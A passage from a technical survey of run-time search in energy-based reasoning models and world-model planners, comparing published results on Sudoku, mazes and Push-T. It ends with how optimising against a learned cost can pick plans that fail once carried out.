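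Du and colleagues warned of this problem in 2022, when they introduced IREM (Iterative Reasoning as Energy Minimization) and trained it with five descent steps. Their remedy was a replay buffer, which stores the results of earlier runs so that some later runs can start from them. In the example, if half the runs start from 0 and the other half start where those runs end, b moves from 1.33 to about 1.19. Varying the number of steps also helps. Training on an equal mix of two-step and ten-step runs from 0 moves b to about 1.12, because a ten-step run ends almost exactly at the minimum.

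On a task of finding the shortest distances between points in a network, the replay buffer cut IREM's average squared error from 0.049 to 0.029. Backpropagating through only the last descent step then cut memory use to a third without hurting accuracy. The resulting model, trained on networks of up to 10 points, had an error of 0.046 on networks of 15 points, compared with 0.108 for the best alternative. Running more descent steps also reduced its errors on harder problems. But IREM was barely better than the alternatives at inverting difficult matrices, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that it struggles when answers are discrete, like the digits in a Sudoku.

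### From smooth landscapes to sharp ones

*Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (Du, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2024) introduced IRED, which replaces IREM's single energy function with a sequence of ten. The first functions are smooth and easy to descend, and the last are sharp enough to locate the answer precisely. IRED takes several descent steps on each function and starts the next one from the result.

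Blurring the double valley shows why this can work. If we replace the energy at each x with its average over normally distributed shifts with a standard deviation of 0.6, the barrier disappears and a single minimum remains, near x = −0.36. Descent on the blurred curve reaches that point from any start, and descent on the original curve then leads from there to the global minimum at x = −1.04. (IRED blurs the distribution of right answers instead of the energy, for a similar purpose.) Blurring doesn't always help, because it also fills in narrow valleys. If the better valley is narrow and the worse one is wide, the blurred minimum may lie on the worse valley's side.

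IRED trains its network by adding random noise to a correct answer and making the slope of the energy match the noise, so that a downhill step removes some of it. This avoids running descent to the answer and backpropagating through it. Matching the noise shapes the energy landscape only around correct answers, so a distant wrong answer could still have lower energy. A second loss therefore trains the network to give correct answers lower energy than corrupted ones.

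Du, Mao and Tenenbaum trained IRED on Sudoku puzzles with 31 to 42 digits already filled in, then tested it on similar puzzles and on harder ones with 17 to 34 digits.

| Model | Similar puzzles solved | Harder puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| IRED | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| IREM | 93.5% | 24.6% |
| RRN (a recurrent network) | 99.8% | 28.6% |
| Diffusion model | 66.1% | 10.3% |

Extra steps helped most on the harder puzzles. In a version without the second loss, taking several steps per landscape instead of one raised the success rate from 45.1% to 59.7% on the harder puzzles, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on the similar ones. So part of the shortfall was a search gap that more computation reduced.

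Some of IRED's remaining failures have a different cause. Du, Mao and Tenenbaum found that the network sometimes gives an invalid board a lower energy than the correct one. This is a model gap, so even an ideal global optimiser would get those puzzles wrong every time.

### Energy-Based Transformers

Gladstone and colleagues built their Energy-Based Transformer by applying training through descent to the transformer, the standard architecture of language models. To make the landscape easier to search, they added a replay buffer, random noise in the descent steps, and random variation in the size and number of steps.

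Their best-known result is that extra computation at run time improved the model's predictions by up to 29%. They measured this in perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. On a bracket-matching test called Dyck Languages, the model started at about 125, and a 29% improvement would bring this down to about 89, which is real progress but still leaves the model very uncertain.

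The baseline for the 29% improvement was an ordinary transformer, which computes each prediction in a single pass, so its own improvement was zero by design. Language models normally use extra computation by writing out their reasoning before answering. Gladstone and colleagues report that their models were too small to benefit from this, so the experiment doesn't show whether descent works better than written reasoning.

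They also removed the additions one at a time to see how much each contributed. The table shows the improvement in perplexity on the bracket-matching test, which differs from the text the model trained on.

| Training | More steps | More steps and several candidates |
|---|---|---|
| All additions | 7.19% | 18.7% |
| No noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| No replay buffer | 14.8% | 17.8% |
| Fixed number of steps | 0.00% | 9.65% |
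| Fixed step size | −1.47% | 0.19% |

With a fixed step size during training, longer descent made the predictions slightly worse. This may be because, as in the bowl example, a network that always trains with the same steps can learn to reach the right answer after those steps without having an energy minimum there.

Without noise, one long run gained 17.2%, and choosing among several candidates added nothing, perhaps because the runs ended in much the same place. With noise, a single run gained less, but the candidates differed enough for selection to help. The best combination beat the best single run by only 1.5 percentage points. These figures come from one dataset, so small differences may not mean much.

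The benefit of selecting the best of five candidates grew during training, from 4–8% to 10–14%. Gladstone and colleagues expect larger gains in models trained on about a thousand times as much text, but this extrapolates the trend far beyond the range they tested.

In *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory*, Malloy, Rajput and colleagues (2026) trained their own Energy-Based Transformer, which has 191 million parameters (adjustable weights) and is small for a language model. They tested it on two sets of science questions, nearly all with four possible answers.

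| Descent steps | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 26.4% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 55% | 26.6% | 0.65 |
| 4 | 53% | 25.6% | 1.25 |
| 8 | 51% | 27.2% | 2.45 |
| 10 | 55% | 26.6% | 3.07 |

Ten steps took almost nine times as long as one and brought no steady gain. The OpenBookQA scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. The differences between rows are small enough to be due to chance, since the first set had only 100 questions and the second only 500.

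The extra steps did change the model's answers. On OpenBookQA, it answered 36.4% of the questions correctly with at least one of the five settings, but no single setting scored above 27.2%. Longer descent therefore seems to have made about as many answers wrong as it corrected. This is consistent with the perplexity results, because a model can give the right answer a higher probability without ranking it first. Lower perplexity may therefore not make a model better at answering questions.

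Malloy and colleagues also tried choosing the number of steps separately for each question, based on 20 earlier questions. This raised the scores to 58% and 29.4%. They chose the method's settings using the same questions they evaluated it on, so the true improvement may be smaller.

Another energy-based language model raises doubts about whether descent is responsible for good performance. In *NRGPT*, Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025) worked out the conditions under which each pass through their network lowers an energy, and found that meeting them doesn't necessarily produce the best model. They also trained the model to give the right word after a fixed number of steps, whether or not it had reached a minimum by then.

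### Energy-Based Reasoners

The strongest evidence that a larger search budget helps comes from *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026). Its model runs descent on a latent state, a list of numbers for each cell of the puzzle, rather than on the answer itself. A simple readout then turns this state into digits. The numbers in the latent state, unlike digits, can change by small amounts, which makes gradient steps possible.

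Each step adds noise to the state, moves it toward lower energy and rescales it to stay on a sphere. The model takes 21 of these steps in each iteration. For Sudoku, it trains with at most 4 iterations and can run for 64 iterations (1,344 steps) at test time.

A candidate that has stopped moving may still be wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore added a convergence loss, which rewards the model for settling when its answer is right and penalises it for settling when its answer is wrong. Let r be the average change in the state per step, relative to the state's size, near the end of an iteration. The model computes

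p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(δ − r)/κ))

where δ is a threshold and κ controls how sharply p changes around it. A state that has almost stopped has a p near 1. With the values used for Sudoku, 0.25 for δ and 0.05 for κ, a state that changes by 5% per step has a p of 0.98. Its penalty is about 0.02 if the answer is right and about 4 if it is wrong. For a state that still changes by 45% per step, the penalties are the other way round.

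In a test with one training run per version, removing this loss cut accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of difficult puzzles, from 98.96% to 45.32%. Accuracy was 92.42% without the loss but with a separate output that learned when to stop.

The convergence loss relies partly on noise or large steps to keep a wrong candidate moving. Under pure descent, with no noise and sufficiently small steps, a candidate on a smooth landscape over a sphere would always slow down eventually, even at a wrong answer.

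Chen and colleagues trained the full model on 1,000 puzzles, each with about 1,000 variants, and tested it on 422,786 others. When there were several candidates, the model returned the one with the lowest energy.

| Iterations | 1 candidate | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.04% | 98.21% | 99.15% | 99.57% |
| 16 | 96.83% | 99.37% | 99.69% | 99.81% |
| 32 | 98.74% | 99.73% | 99.84% | 99.89% |
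| 64 | 99.41% | 99.85% | 99.90% | 99.92% |

With one candidate, the three doublings of the number of iterations removed 60%, 60% and 53% of the remaining errors. This passes the earlier test of smooth conversion, which required each doubling to remove at least a fifth of the remaining gap, although here the gap is measured in puzzles solved instead of energy. The gains in percentage points shrink from 4.8 to 1.9 to 0.7. With eight candidates, the share of errors removed also shrinks, from 56% to 42% to 27%.

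The two ways of spending computation worked about equally well here. One candidate with 64 iterations solved 99.41% of the puzzles, while eight candidates with 8 iterations each solved 99.57%. The difference is about as large as the variation between training runs.

Restarts helped less than they would have if runs failed independently. If a run of 8 iterations had the same 8% chance of failing on every puzzle, three runs would all fail on only 0.05% of puzzles. The model actually got 1.8% wrong with three candidates. Some puzzles must be much harder for it than others, so after one run fails, the next is more likely to fail too.

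If the model stops when the slope becomes small enough, it matches the accuracy of running all 64 iterations but uses 5.6 on average. Most puzzles finish quickly, and only a few need the extra steps.

Some runs, however, settle in a stable state that gives a wrong answer, which Chen and colleagues call a spurious minimum. These states usually have a higher energy than the correct answer, so choosing the candidate with the lowest energy worked better than choosing the one with the smallest slope. It scored close to an "oracle" that picks a correct candidate whenever there is one, so most of the remaining errors on Sudoku were search failures, in which no candidate was correct.

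The model did worse on Maze-Hard, which asks for the shortest path through a 30-by-30 maze. It scored 87.4% with one candidate and 88.3% with five. Part of the shortfall comes from the benchmark, which accepts only one path even if others are equally short. When any shortest path is counted as correct, the scores rise to 94.1% and 94.8%. Using five candidates instead of one removed only 12% of the remaining errors, compared with 83% on Sudoku. Chen and colleagues suggest that 1,000 mazes without variants may be too few to learn from, but they didn't test this.

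In an earlier version of the maze energy, the total was a sum of contributions from individual squares, and the network had learned to give squares on the path negative contributions. A long detour could therefore have a lower energy than a shorter path, so better search would have made the answers worse. The researchers fixed this by preventing negative contributions.

Some puzzles have many correct answers, which makes training harder because a loss that compares every run with one stored solution penalises the other correct ones. Chen and colleagues tested this on the N-Queens puzzle, in which a player places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. During training, they ran two candidates at a time and corrected only the better one, comparing it with the nearest valid solution. On an 8 by 8 board, these changes raised accuracy with one candidate from 65.4% to 100%. On a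 10 by 10 board, 20 runs per puzzle found 92% of the different solutions that 20 runs could have found.

### Wrong fixed points

Several other puzzle-solving networks refine a latent state, but they learn the update directly instead of deriving it from an energy. They can still get stuck at a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged. For plain descent, the fixed points are where the slope is zero. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zirui Ren and Ziming Liu, who found that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network of this type, sometimes gets stuck at wrong fixed points.

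Getting stuck would explain why this model gains so little from extra computation. On Sudoku-Extreme, it solved 50.4% of the puzzles with 8 iterations and 65.4% with 320, so 40 times as much computation removed only 30% of its errors. The energy-based model, with one candidate, removed 93% of its errors with eight times as much computation.

Models can also deal with wrong fixed points without an explicit energy. Benhao Huang, Zhengyang Geng and Zico Kolter introduced Equilibrium Reasoners in 2026. These models learn updates that make correct answers into attractors, which are states that the updates approach from many starting points. They also use noise, as well as damping to make the updates smaller. Chen and colleagues report that this method solved 93.0% of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles with one candidate and 99.8% with 128. Their own model reached similar accuracy with about 345 times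 less computation at run time.

To test whether the energy itself helps, Chen and colleagues replaced the descent step in their model with a directly learned update and kept the rest of the training setup. Accuracy fell from 98.96% to 60.05%. This suggests the energy contributes a lot within this system. But other networks with directly learned updates score far above 60%, so the training setup may suit descent better.

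### What the training contributes

The Sudoku results are good evidence that a larger search budget can make descent much more accurate, but only weak evidence that it turns descent into global search. Training on about a million boards with known solutions had already shaped the energy landscape so that short runs ended at the right answers. At a slightly looser stopping threshold, the model solves a typical puzzle in about 75 steps. The descent rule alone wouldn't achieve this on an arbitrary energy function, and the 3-SAT argument shows that training can't make every hard problem quick to descend while keeping its minima in the right places.

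Breadth-first search, which explores all paths one step at a time, finds a shortest path through every maze in Maze-Hard. It needs no training and would do the same on a much larger maze given enough time. Even with five candidates, the trained model fails on about 5% of the mazes, which come from the same source as its training examples. IRED's accuracy falls from 99.4% to 62.1% on puzzles with fewer digits filled in, which also suggests that a trained energy function works best on problems like those it was trained on.

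Changing the rules would be a more demanding test. In one version of Sudoku, each of the two diagonals must also contain every digit once. If a user added a term for this rule to the energy at run time, an ideal global optimiser would find the new minimum immediately. A trained reasoner might not, because its training shaped the original landscape and the new term could create minima it has never encountered. Dai and Du present combining energies as a major advantage of energy-based models, but note that it works in practice only if the system can search the combined landscape.

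The experiments also cover a narrow range of models and tasks. The Energy-Based Reasoners have 1.8 to 7.1 million parameters and train in a few hours on a single GPU. All their tasks are puzzles whose answers a computer can check, and wrong answers have no further consequences.

An agent acting in the world would be harder to train this way because designers can't usually supply the correct plan for every situation, and the agent may wrongly predict the results of its actions. IRED's path-finding test comes closest to this problem. The model receives a goal and a complete map of a network, and it succeeds if its first move brings it closer to the goal. It succeeded 92.6% of the time on maps with 15 points and 91.9% on maps with 25. But the map was always accurate, so the test didn't show what happens when an agent has to predict the effects of its own actions. Chen and colleagues leave planning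 with world models to future work.

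## Diffusion planners and world-model planners

Two kinds of planner use run-time search to choose actions. A diffusion planner turns random noise into a whole trajectory, which is a list of the states an agent will pass through and the actions that take it there. A world-model planner looks for the sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is closest to a goal. Both can benefit from more computation for search, but the benefit depends on how they use it.

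### Turning noise into a trajectory

To train a diffusion planner, designers add random noise to recorded trajectories, in amounts ranging from a little to enough to make them unrecognisable. A network learns to estimate the noise. At run time, the planner starts with pure noise and uses the network's estimates to remove some of it at each step, until a clean trajectory remains.

This process is closely related to descent. If q_t is the distribution of trajectories at noise level t, a perfect network's estimate of the noise is

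−σ_t ∇ log q_t(x)

where σ_t is the amount of noise. This is σ_t times the slope of the energy −log q_t, so removing noise moves the trajectory downhill. Each noise level has its own energy, and the energies go from smooth to sharp, as in IRED.

These energies measure how unusual a trajectory is compared with the recordings, so a low energy doesn't mean the trajectory suits the task. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, add a verifier, a function f that scores trajectories, and sample from a distribution proportional to

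p(x) f(x)^λ

where p is the distribution the network has learned and λ is the verifier's weight. The corresponding energy is −log p(x) − λ log f(x).

In the maze experiments, the verifier's part of this energy is λ times the sum of L² over all points of the trajectory. L is zero for a point in the open, and for a point inside a wall it is the distance to the wall's nearest side. A trajectory can have no penalty and still be impossible, because two consecutive points can lie on opposite sides of a wall. The planner relies on the learned distribution to make such jumps unlikely.

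### Local and global search in a maze

In Zhang and colleagues' local search, the planner repeats three steps at each noise level. It removes some noise, shifts the trajectory in the direction that improves the verifier's score, and adds noise to return to the same level. They prove that with small enough steps this is Langevin dynamics on a series of energies. Following the verifier's gradient alone could produce trajectories unlike any in the recordings, but removing and adding noise pulls them back toward the recorded ones.

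Global search compares different denoising paths. In the breadth-first version, the planner denoises a group of trajectories in parallel, pausing at a few noise levels to estimate each finished trajectory and score it. It then makes more copies of the better ones. If four trajectories score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the simplest rule keeps two copies of the first, one each of the second and third, and none of the fourth. The two copies then receive different noise and develop into different trajectories.

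The depth-first version follows one trajectory until its estimated score falls below a threshold, then adds noise and tries again from there. Adding a little noise usually leads to a similar route, while going back to pure noise restarts the search.

Zhang and colleagues tested these methods in two large mazes, where the agent had to get from the bottom left to the top right. Sampling without search rarely succeeded, and more local search steps improved the results. Combining local and global search produced success rates above 90% in both mazes, and both global methods needed less computation than best-of-N.

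In their explanation, local search gets stuck because Langevin dynamics struggles to move between distant groups of good trajectories, although it would eventually do so. In a maze, small changes can move a route off the corner of a wall, but moving it to another corridor would mean dragging it through the walls in between, where the penalty is high. Global search avoids this barrier by generating other routes from noise.

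Each success rate comes from about 40 attempts at a single start and goal, so a measured 90% is compatible with a true rate of about 77% to 96%. Because the verifier used the true map of the maze, the experiment shows what search can achieve with accurate information about the walls, which a robot in an unfamiliar building wouldn't have.

*Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* (2025) also turns denoising into a tree search. The follow-up, *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion* (2025), reports that ordinary diffusion planners did much worse in giant mazes than in medium ones. The tree search kept its high success rate but took a long time to plan.

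### Why more denoising steps stop helping

The simplest way to use more computation in a diffusion model is to remove the noise in more, smaller steps, but this soon stops helping. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) reports that the gains typically level off after a few dozen steps. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) finds almost no improvement beyond 16 to 32 steps when generating text, and Zhang and colleagues' maze planner stopped improving at 16.

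For example, suppose half the recorded routes pass to the left of a table, written as −1, and half pass to the right, written as +1. With a perfect network and no noise added along the way, any starting value above zero leads to the right-hand route. With very few steps, the planner may stop at a value between 0 and 1 that matches neither route, and more steps bring it closer to 1. But no number of steps will take it to the left-hand route, even if someone has since blocked the right. A sampler that adds noise at each step can reach either side, but it reaches each one half the time, however many steps it takes.

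More steps therefore help the planner follow its denoising path accurately, but not choose a better path. To find a better one, it has to try different noise and use a verifier to compare the results. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* found that this kind of search substantially improved generated images where further denoising steps would not.

### Where to spend extra samples

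Cao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories*, work out how to divide a fixed budget among the denoising steps. At a given step, the planner tries K samples of noise and keeps the one that leads to the best estimated score. The expected gain is approximately

s × a(K)

where s is the sensitivity of the score to the noise at that step, and a(K) is the expected largest value among K random numbers from a standard normal distribution. This is about 1.5 for 10 samples, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. Going from a thousand samples to a million therefore increases the gain by only about half.

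The planner should try more samples at the more sensitive steps. Suppose it has ten samples to divide between a step of sensitivity 3 and a step of sensitivity 1. An equal split gives a total gain of 4.65, while the best split, with seven samples at the more sensitive step and three at the other, gives 4.90. In experiments with image models, Cao and colleagues' method needed 20% to 50% fewer network evaluations to match the results of an equal split.

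This requires some knowledge of the sensitivities, which can differ between problems. Cao and colleagues prove that no rule for dividing the budget as the search goes along does well in every case. Two problems can look identical for the first half of the steps, and then further search is worthless in one and twice as valuable in the other. The formula also assumes small steps and a smoothly changing score, so it doesn't cover the sudden improvement when a planner discovers a new corridor.

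*Navigating the Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoff in Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes another difficulty. Early in denoising, when a sample can still change a great deal, it is too blurry to score reliably, and by the time the scores are reliable, it can barely change. The paper's method starts with many samples, reduces the number along the way, and gives early scores less weight. This improved image generation without extra compute. A planner should face the same conflict with routes, because it has to choose a corridor early, when its estimate of the finished route is poor.

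### Gradients, samples and averages

DINO-WM, a world model that many planning studies use, converts each camera image into a 16-by-16 grid of features and predicts how the grid will change when the agent acts. The energy of a plan is the distance between the predicted final grid and the grid for an image of the goal, sometimes plus a smaller term for the agent's position. Three common ways to lower this energy are gradient descent, the cross-entropy method and model predictive path integral control.

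Gradient-based planning is local descent. The planner works backwards through the predictions to calculate how each action affects the final distance, then adjusts every action slightly.

The cross-entropy method (CEM), the baseline for the learned planners described earlier, searches without gradients. It draws many plans from a normal distribution, keeps the best few, fits a new normal distribution to them and repeats. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard setting with 30 rounds of 300 plans, keeping the best 10 each round, so a decision takes 9,000 evaluations. *Sparse Planning in Visual World Models via Cost Gradients* (2026) uses the same number of plans and rounds, and each plan requires six predictions, so a decision takes 54,000 predictions.

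In the double valley, whether CEM finds the deeper valley depends on its starting distribution. If the first 300 candidates come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 59 have a lower energy than the bottom of the shallower valley. The best 10 therefore all lie in the deeper valley, and CEM crosses the barrier in its first round. But if the distribution starts with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3, the chance that any of the 300 lands in the deeper valley is about 1 in 40,000, and CEM settles in the shallower one. The spread also shrinks over the rounds, so a search that starts broad becomes local.

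Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) adds random changes to its current plan and then averages the resulting plans, weighting a plan with energy E in proportion to exp(−E/T), as in the Boltzmann distribution. MPPI can also reach past a barrier if its random changes are large enough. But if the two best plans go round opposite sides of a table, their average may run into it.

CEM and MPPI therefore lie between local descent and global search. They compare plans over a wider area than descent does, but they guarantee nothing about plans they haven't sampled.

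### GRASP

Gradient-based planning becomes unreliable over long horizons because each prediction feeds into the next. If every step multiplies the effect of a small change by 1.2, a change in the first action has about 9,000 times the effect after 50 steps. With a factor of 0.8, the effect almost disappears. The planning objective also has bad local minima, since a successful plan may have to move away from the goal before approaching it.

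*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* introduces a planner called GRASP to deal with both problems. GRASP treats the intermediate states as free variables, which it adjusts along with the actions. The basic energy is

Σ ‖F(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖²

where F is the world model, s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and the first and last states are fixed at the start and the goal. The sum measures how far the proposed states are from what the world model predicts. If a plan can reach the goal exactly, the lowest energy is zero, and the actions that achieve it also solve the original problem.

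This formulation lets the planner change the middle of a route without immediately changing everything after it. The planner can also compute all the predictions in parallel. The basic energy compares only neighbouring states, so no gradient has to pass through 50 predictions in a row. GRASP adds random noise to the states at each step to keep them from settling on a route through a wall. It adds no noise to the actions, because finding the right route often depends on finding one or a few intermediate states.

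GRASP also ignores the gradient with respect to each prediction's input state, since the planner could otherwise exploit errors in the network. To replace some of the lost guidance, it rewards every predicted state for being close to the goal. With these changes, the updates no longer follow the gradient of any single energy, so GRASP regularly returns to the original problem for a few steps of ordinary gradient descent.

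The paper tests the planners with DINO-WM on Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Each planner made 500 attempts at each horizon. LatCo is an earlier planner that also treats states as free variables.

| Planner | 40 steps | 50 steps | 60 steps | 70 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 61.4% | 30.2% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| Gradient descent | 51.0% | 37.6% | 16.4% | 12.0% | 6.4% |
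| LatCo | 15.0% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRASP | 59.0% | 43.4% | 26.2% | 16.0% | 10.4% |

GRASP did best from 50 steps onwards and was also faster. At 50 steps, its successful searches took a median of 15 seconds, compared with 76 for gradient descent and 96 for CEM. But at 80 steps it still failed about nine times out of ten.

LatCo's results show that free intermediate states aren't enough by themselves. In tests at 40 steps, removing the periodic gradient descent cut GRASP's success rate from 59.0% to 1.6%, and restoring the ignored gradient cut it to 46.6%. Removing the noise reduced it only to 54.8%, a difference that could be due to chance if these tests also used 500 attempts. Doubling the noise reduced it to 50.6%. The evidence that noise helps GRASP escape local minima is therefore weaker than the evidence for its other features.

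The paper counts a plan as successful if the world model predicts it will reach the goal. This is a good way to compare search methods because it leaves out the world model's mistakes, but success rates may be lower when an agent carries out the plans.

### Gradient descent against CEM

In the same paper's tests at shorter horizons, CEM matched or beat gradient descent on all three tasks. On Push-T, the two were almost equal at 10 steps, CEM led by 76% to 69% at 30 steps, and gradient descent led at 50 steps. Longer plans contain more numbers, so a few hundred random samples cover less of the space of possible plans, while a gradient still provides a direction for every action.

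The world model's training can matter as much as the choice of planner. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* also used DINO-WM, with replanning during each attempt:

| Planner | PushT | Wall | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 76% | 80% | 68% |
| CEM | 92% | 82% | 92% |
| Gradient descent, retrained model | 92% | 96% | 98% |

The retraining searches for small changes to the states and actions that most increase the model's prediction error, then trains the model to predict correctly under those changes too. This made the energy landscape smoother and widened the basin around the best plan. With the retrained model, gradient descent matched or beat CEM in about a tenth of the time. Retraining on the planner's own action sequences, with the simulator supplying the correct outcomes, barely changed the landscape and did not improve gradient-based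 planning.

Restarts can also help gradient planners. *CriticJEPA* (2026) reports that different restarts of H-JEPA, which uses gradients to plan subgoals and then actions, solved different sets of tasks with the same world model. An agent could benefit from restarts if it could pick out the successful plans, but the world model ranked H-JEPA's plans barely better than chance.

These comparisons don't settle which method suits other world models. Jia and colleagues used CEM for both DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, a similar model. They note that V-JEPA 2, another visual world model, also plans by sampling.

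### Replanning

In model predictive control, an agent plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first one or few, observes the result and plans again. It may never reach the bad part of a poor plan, and it uses each new observation to correct errors in its predictions. Each round of planning can also serve as another restart of the search.

Suppose a robot is stuck behind a table and runs a new search before each decision, with a 20% chance of finding the way round each time. Over ten decisions, it has an 89% chance of finding the route at least once. But if getting round takes five decisions and every search starts afresh, the chance of choosing that route five times in a row is 0.03%. The robot would keep starting the detour and abandoning it. It can avoid this by keeping the previous plan as a candidate and replacing it only when a new search finds something better.

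A warm start has the opposite risk, because descent that starts from a stuck plan will probably stay stuck. Replanning doesn't make up for a short horizon either. Friston and colleagues' rat replanned after every move and still got trapped behind the shock squares. Replanning also doesn't help after an irreversible mistake, such as dropping the tray of glasses.

It is hard to tell how much replanning contributed to the published results. Gradient descent solved 76% of the PushT tasks with replanning in one paper and 69% without it in the other, but the papers also used different goals and planning losses.

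### What a larger budget buys when the score is accurate

When a plan fails, a larger search budget can help only if the planner missed a better plan. Jia and colleagues test for this on tasks with a known solution. When CEM fails, they compare the known solution's energy with the energies of the plans CEM sampled. If the known solution has the lowest energy, they call the result a search failure, because CEM would have chosen that solution if it had sampled it.

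CEM failed on 34 of 96 PushT tasks with DINO-WM and on 28 with JEPA-WM. Search failures accounted for 29 and 23 of these. On a smaller set of 64 tasks, the researchers also ran 900 of the plans that CEM had considered for each task. Choosing perfectly among these would have prevented only 3 of CEM's 20 failures, because CEM mostly lacked good candidates.

Quadrupling the size of the search brought the agent closer to the goal when it carried out the plan, but only on tasks where most failures were search failures, and the improvement was clear only with DINO-WM. On two other groups of tasks, Metaworld and RoboCasa, most failures came from inaccurate scores.

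Guiding the search towards promising plans improved results with less computation. When the researchers restricted CEM to plans that ended with the pusher in the right place, its failures on the 64 tasks fell from 20 to 8. On the 96 tasks, they added 100 action sequences from recorded demonstrations to CEM's final candidates and used the world model to select among them. This took 1–2% more evaluations and raised the number of successes from 62 to 78 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 82 with JEPA-WM.

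A larger budget therefore produces better plans when the score is accurate and the planner uses the budget to try new candidates in promising regions. None of these planners comes close to guaranteeing that it will find the global minimum. If the world model is wrong about the lowest-energy plan, finding that plan would not have solved the tasks that CEM failed.

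## When lower predicted cost means a worse action

A planner that uses a learned energy searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Some plans have a low predicted cost because they are good, and others because the network underestimates their cost. The search cannot distinguish the two, so searching harder can produce a worse action.

### Selecting on error

Suppose ten plans are equally good, each with a true cost of zero, and the network's prediction for each is off by an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each prediction is right on average, but the planner picks the lowest, and the lowest of ten such predictions averages −1.54. The chosen plan's true cost is still zero, so the planner underestimates it by about 1.5 on average. With 1,000 plans, the average underestimate is 3.2.

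Smith and Winkler's *The optimizer's curse* (2006) showed that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same result for an agent that minimises an estimated cost. The lowest estimate is never higher than the estimate for the best plan, so if the estimates are unbiased, it is on average no higher than the best plan's true cost. The chosen plan's true cost can't be lower than the best plan's, so on average it is at least as high as the agent predicted.

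In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because errors then less often determine which option is chosen.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows that if true costs and errors are both normally distributed, a fraction h² of the winner's apparent advantage over the average candidate is real, on average. Here h² is the share of the variance in predicted costs that comes from true differences. If true costs and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, h² is one half. The best-looking of ten plans then seems 2.2 better than average but is really 1.1 better, while the best-looking of 1,000 seems 4.6 better but is really 2.3 better.

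In this case extra search makes the agent more overconfident, but its plans still improve, so the optimiser's curse alone doesn't explain why a longer search would make the outcome worse.

An agent that considers one new plan at a time can choose a worse plan even if it switches only when the new plan has a lower predicted cost. Suppose the true cost of each new plan is 1 higher than that of the current plan, and the error in comparing them is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The new plan looks better about 16% of the time, and the error averages 1.53 in those cases. Each switch raises the true cost by 1 even though the predicted cost falls.

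### Errors that grow with the search

More search can also hurt when the largest errors are among the plans that look best. Suppose the network predicts most plans correctly, and their costs follow a standard normal distribution. One plan in a thousand is a disaster with a true cost of 10, but the network predicts −5. A planner that samples plans at random and keeps the one with the lowest prediction gets these averages:

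| Plans sampled | Predicted cost | True cost | Chance of choosing a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.57 | −1.42 | 1% |
| 30 | −2.13 | −1.69 | 3% |
| 100 | −2.74 | −1.32 | 10% |
| 1,000 | −4.35 | 5.13 | 63% |

The predicted cost improves at every budget, while the true cost is best at around 30 samples.

These errors need not be random. In a noise-free example from *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), a model too simple for the problem leads the optimiser to choose a treatment at full strength. If the best strength is 0.9 of the maximum and gives an outcome of 100, the model predicts 95 for full strength, but the true outcome is zero. The model can fit the available data well and still be badly wrong at the extreme the optimiser chooses, because most of the data lie elsewhere.

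### Planners that lose problems they had solved

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) found a similar pattern in released world models. They call a plan adversarial if the world model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when carried out. In their Wall task, an agent has to go through a door into another room. The planner, CEM, repeatedly samples plans around the best ones so far, and it used the world model DINO-WM to predict their results. On each of 148 problems, the researchers carried out CEM's current plan after every iteration, always from the same starting state.

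CEM's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Over the first 30 iterations the predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost, measured in the simulator, rose after the eleventh.

With another world model, LeWM, the success rate fell from a peak of 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another navigation task. These drops are small for samples of 200 problems, but the gap between predicted and true cost also grew on both tasks.

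CEM was minimising its energy even when its plans failed. Tian and colleagues could compare a failing plan with an earlier successful one on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems, and the failing plan had the lower predicted cost every time.

They then tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, counting the problems that a planner solved at some iteration but failed with its final plan. Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved:

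| Planner and task | World model | Share lost | Solved problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI on Wall | DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| CEM on Wall | DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| CEM on Reacher | LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| MPPI on Wall | JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
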